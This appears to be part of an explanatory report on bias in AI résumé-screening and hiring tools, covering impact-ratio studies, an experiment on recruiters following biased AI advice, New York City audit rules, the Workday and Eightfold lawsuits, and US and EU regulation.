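| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
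| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate model and the only one whose ratios all stayed above four fifths. For gender alone, GPT-4o came closer to parity.

Anzenberg and colleagues give selection rates for individual groups for three of the models. These rates do not show a preference for White candidates over Black ones, despite the low race ratios.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
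|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native American candidates with Asian ones. It is uncertain by 0.071 either way, so the true value could be above 0.8. GPT-4o selected Black candidates at 96% of the rate for White candidates, and Llama 4 Maverick did so at 94%.

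The design of the accuracy comparison favours Match Score, because Eightfold trained it on past hiring decisions, while the language models received no examples. If recruiters could see the Match Score when choosing whom to interview, the comparison would also be partly circular, because the score would have influenced the outcomes it was supposed to predict. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on general models for hiring without extensive safeguards. Their results support caution about these models, all from 2025 or earlier, with this prompt and cut-off. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison before an employer could treat it as a reason to buy Match Score.

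### Why unequal rates don't prove unequal treatment

The models never saw applicants' names, so names can't explain the differences between groups in Eightfold's data. The models may have responded to other clues, such as a college or a club. The groups may also have had different experience or applied for different jobs.

An impact ratio can be low simply because groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a model passes 80% of applicants for software jobs and 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs, whatever their race. Of 100 Asian applicants, 75 apply for software jobs and 25 for warehouse jobs, so 70 pass. Of 100 Hispanic applicants, 25 apply for software jobs and 75 for warehouse jobs, so 50 pass. The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71, although the model passes both groups at the same rate for each job.

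Combining jobs can also hide a difference. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. Pymetrics then trains models to identify applicants who play like current employees in the role, and some jobs share a model. The software doesn't use a language model or read résumés, but this is the largest independent study of screening software's effects on real applicants.

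Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each job separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had declared their race. They calculated a ratio for Black applicants in 772 jobs. In 10.6% of these, the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested. That 10.6% of jobs received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the equivalent figures were 5.3% of jobs and 15% of applications.

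The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes them as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants who applied for at least one such job were higher, at 31% and 19%. The study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without the software, so it can't show that the tools "increase racial bias", as the summary also states.

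Even a low ratio within one job doesn't show what caused it. In US law, it would normally begin a disparate impact argument, which the employer could answer by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. For pymetrics, that answer would depend on whether the games predict good work, which Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none. The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so independent decisions at that rate would have shut out only about 3% (0.418⁴). They attribute the excess to employers' reliance on a single vendor. They compare this result with the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict.

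That comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their invented candidates to be about equally appealing, so none was consistently strong or weak. Real applicants differ in appeal, so even employers who judged them separately would reject some of the same people. The pymetrics results therefore show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

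### Whether recruiters correct biased advice

Employers often have a person review the software's recommendations, which would limit the harm if that person noticed and corrected a bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés: two from White men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from a clearly unqualified man. They had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview.

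Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Some recommendations were neutral, some moderately favoured one racial group, and some included only candidates from that group. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how often real embedding models had preferred White names. The table gives the estimated share of cases in which participants chose two White candidates and one other, rather than the reverse.

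| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Recommended only other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the bias almost exactly, in whichever direction it went. They resisted the advice a little only when it was completely one-sided.

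The 90% figure is a share of cases, not of candidates. Participants had to choose three people, so even someone who followed one-sided advice completely would usually pick one candidate from the other group. In the most extreme case, the results imply that each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each candidate from the other group about 55%, which is still an impact ratio of only 0.58.

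Participants who rated the quality of the advice as poor still followed it. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6 points less likely to favour White candidates when the advice recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants first took an Implicit Association Test, which resembles an exercise in some workplace bias training. They seemed to choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes up to 13 points more often, but none of the comparisons was statistically significant.

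The experiment probably exaggerates how far professional recruiters would follow such advice. The participants had nothing at stake, and most had little or no hiring experience. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter might resist advice to reject a plainly better one. But Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of trials in which participants chose the unqualified man, and real recruiters can be careless too.

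These results also weaken the idea that a model's preference for Black candidates would offset human employers' preferences. If recruiters mostly adopt the model's choices, its bias would reach the shortlist largely unchanged. A hiring process is also not shown to be fair just because a human reviews the model's choices. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, so most employers that use such tools may be relying on that review as a safeguard.

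### Published audits in New York City

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer's real cut-off may be much higher, and Gaebler and colleagues found with Texas teachers that changing the cut-off can change which group does better. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, or set a minimum ratio.

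For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool assists a decision enough to be covered, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the rules.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. However, an employer with a poor result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law doesn't apply. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the ratios across all tools in use.

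The city's enforcement did little to close this gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city received only two complaints in those two years, which isn't surprising if applicants don't know that software has screened them. The 17 possible violations concern compliance with the law's requirements, so they aren't evidence that the tools were biased.

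Another weakness Bommasani and colleagues identify is that the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data combined from several employers. With combined data, pymetrics would have passed the four-fifths test, with a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. They recommend calculating the ratio for each job, which would have revealed the jobs with much lower ratios. This would be harder for small employers, because a ratio based on a few dozen applicants can vary a lot by chance.

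### The cases against Workday and Eightfold

*Mobley v. Workday* is a major US lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them, with some rejections arriving within hours. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, summarises the allegations from a Reuters report. Mobley and three other plaintiffs argue that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so repeats past bias. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications.

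No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far settle which claims can go ahead:

- In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday could plausibly count as its customers' "agent", because they may have handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.
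- On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. More than 15,000 have done so.
- On 6 March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unremarkable, since courts had allowed such claims for years.
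- On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer argue that the software had picked up signs of illness, such as medical leave.
- In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists this as the latest decision.

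In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The dispute concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data. The filings describe what the tools do, but don't establish that any of them is a language model. Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might therefore reveal little about how language models judge people.

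Workday's strongest argument is that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the AI features. If the AI didn't affect an applicant's chances, it can't have harmed that person.

Similar stories of rejection can't show whether Workday's screening tools made a difference. According to the plaintiffs, employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, so about 8% of applications led to an offer. Most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not a biased tool had scored them. A better test would compare success rates by race and age at employers with and without the tools, adjusting for job and qualifications. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the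 data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Mobley's résumé also lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from such colleges, but that result isn't evidence about Workday's tools.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants allege that Eightfold's scores are a kind of consumer report, like a credit check, and that the company should have told applicants about them and let them correct mistakes. The two don't have to prove discrimination to win. But if courts accept their argument, applicants could obtain their own scores, which researchers and lawyers could then compare across groups.

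An earlier case needed far less data. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that a tutoring company settled with the EEOC, the federal enforcement agency, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, one applicant was rejected, reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth, and was offered an interview. This was in effect a matched-résumé experiment with a single pair. One pair was persuasive because the software allegedly followed a fixed rule, whereas a language model might have changed its answer by chance.

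### Rules that affect what anyone can prove

US federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told them to give such cases low priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But they now have to gather evidence without the agency's investigators, and the Workday case shows how difficult that is. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's eventual effect on employment law remained unclear.

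Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, one of several measures that *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) discusses. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using their reliance on AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Applicants there still have to show that discrimination occurred.

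The European Union's AI Act would create more evidence in advance. It classes most AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, whether or not they use a language model. Suppliers have to check their data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it to keep logs. Employers have to monitor the system, keep the logs, tell applicants that they are using it and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act also mentions the tendency of overseers to rely too much on a system's output, which Wilson and colleagues observed.

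The start date for these duties is less certain. The Act as passed in 2024 set it at 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for recruitment systems to as late as 2 December 2027, so employers should check the Act's current text before relying on the earlier date. The records will go mainly to regulators and the companies themselves, so independent researchers may still need a vendor's cooperation to study real decisions.
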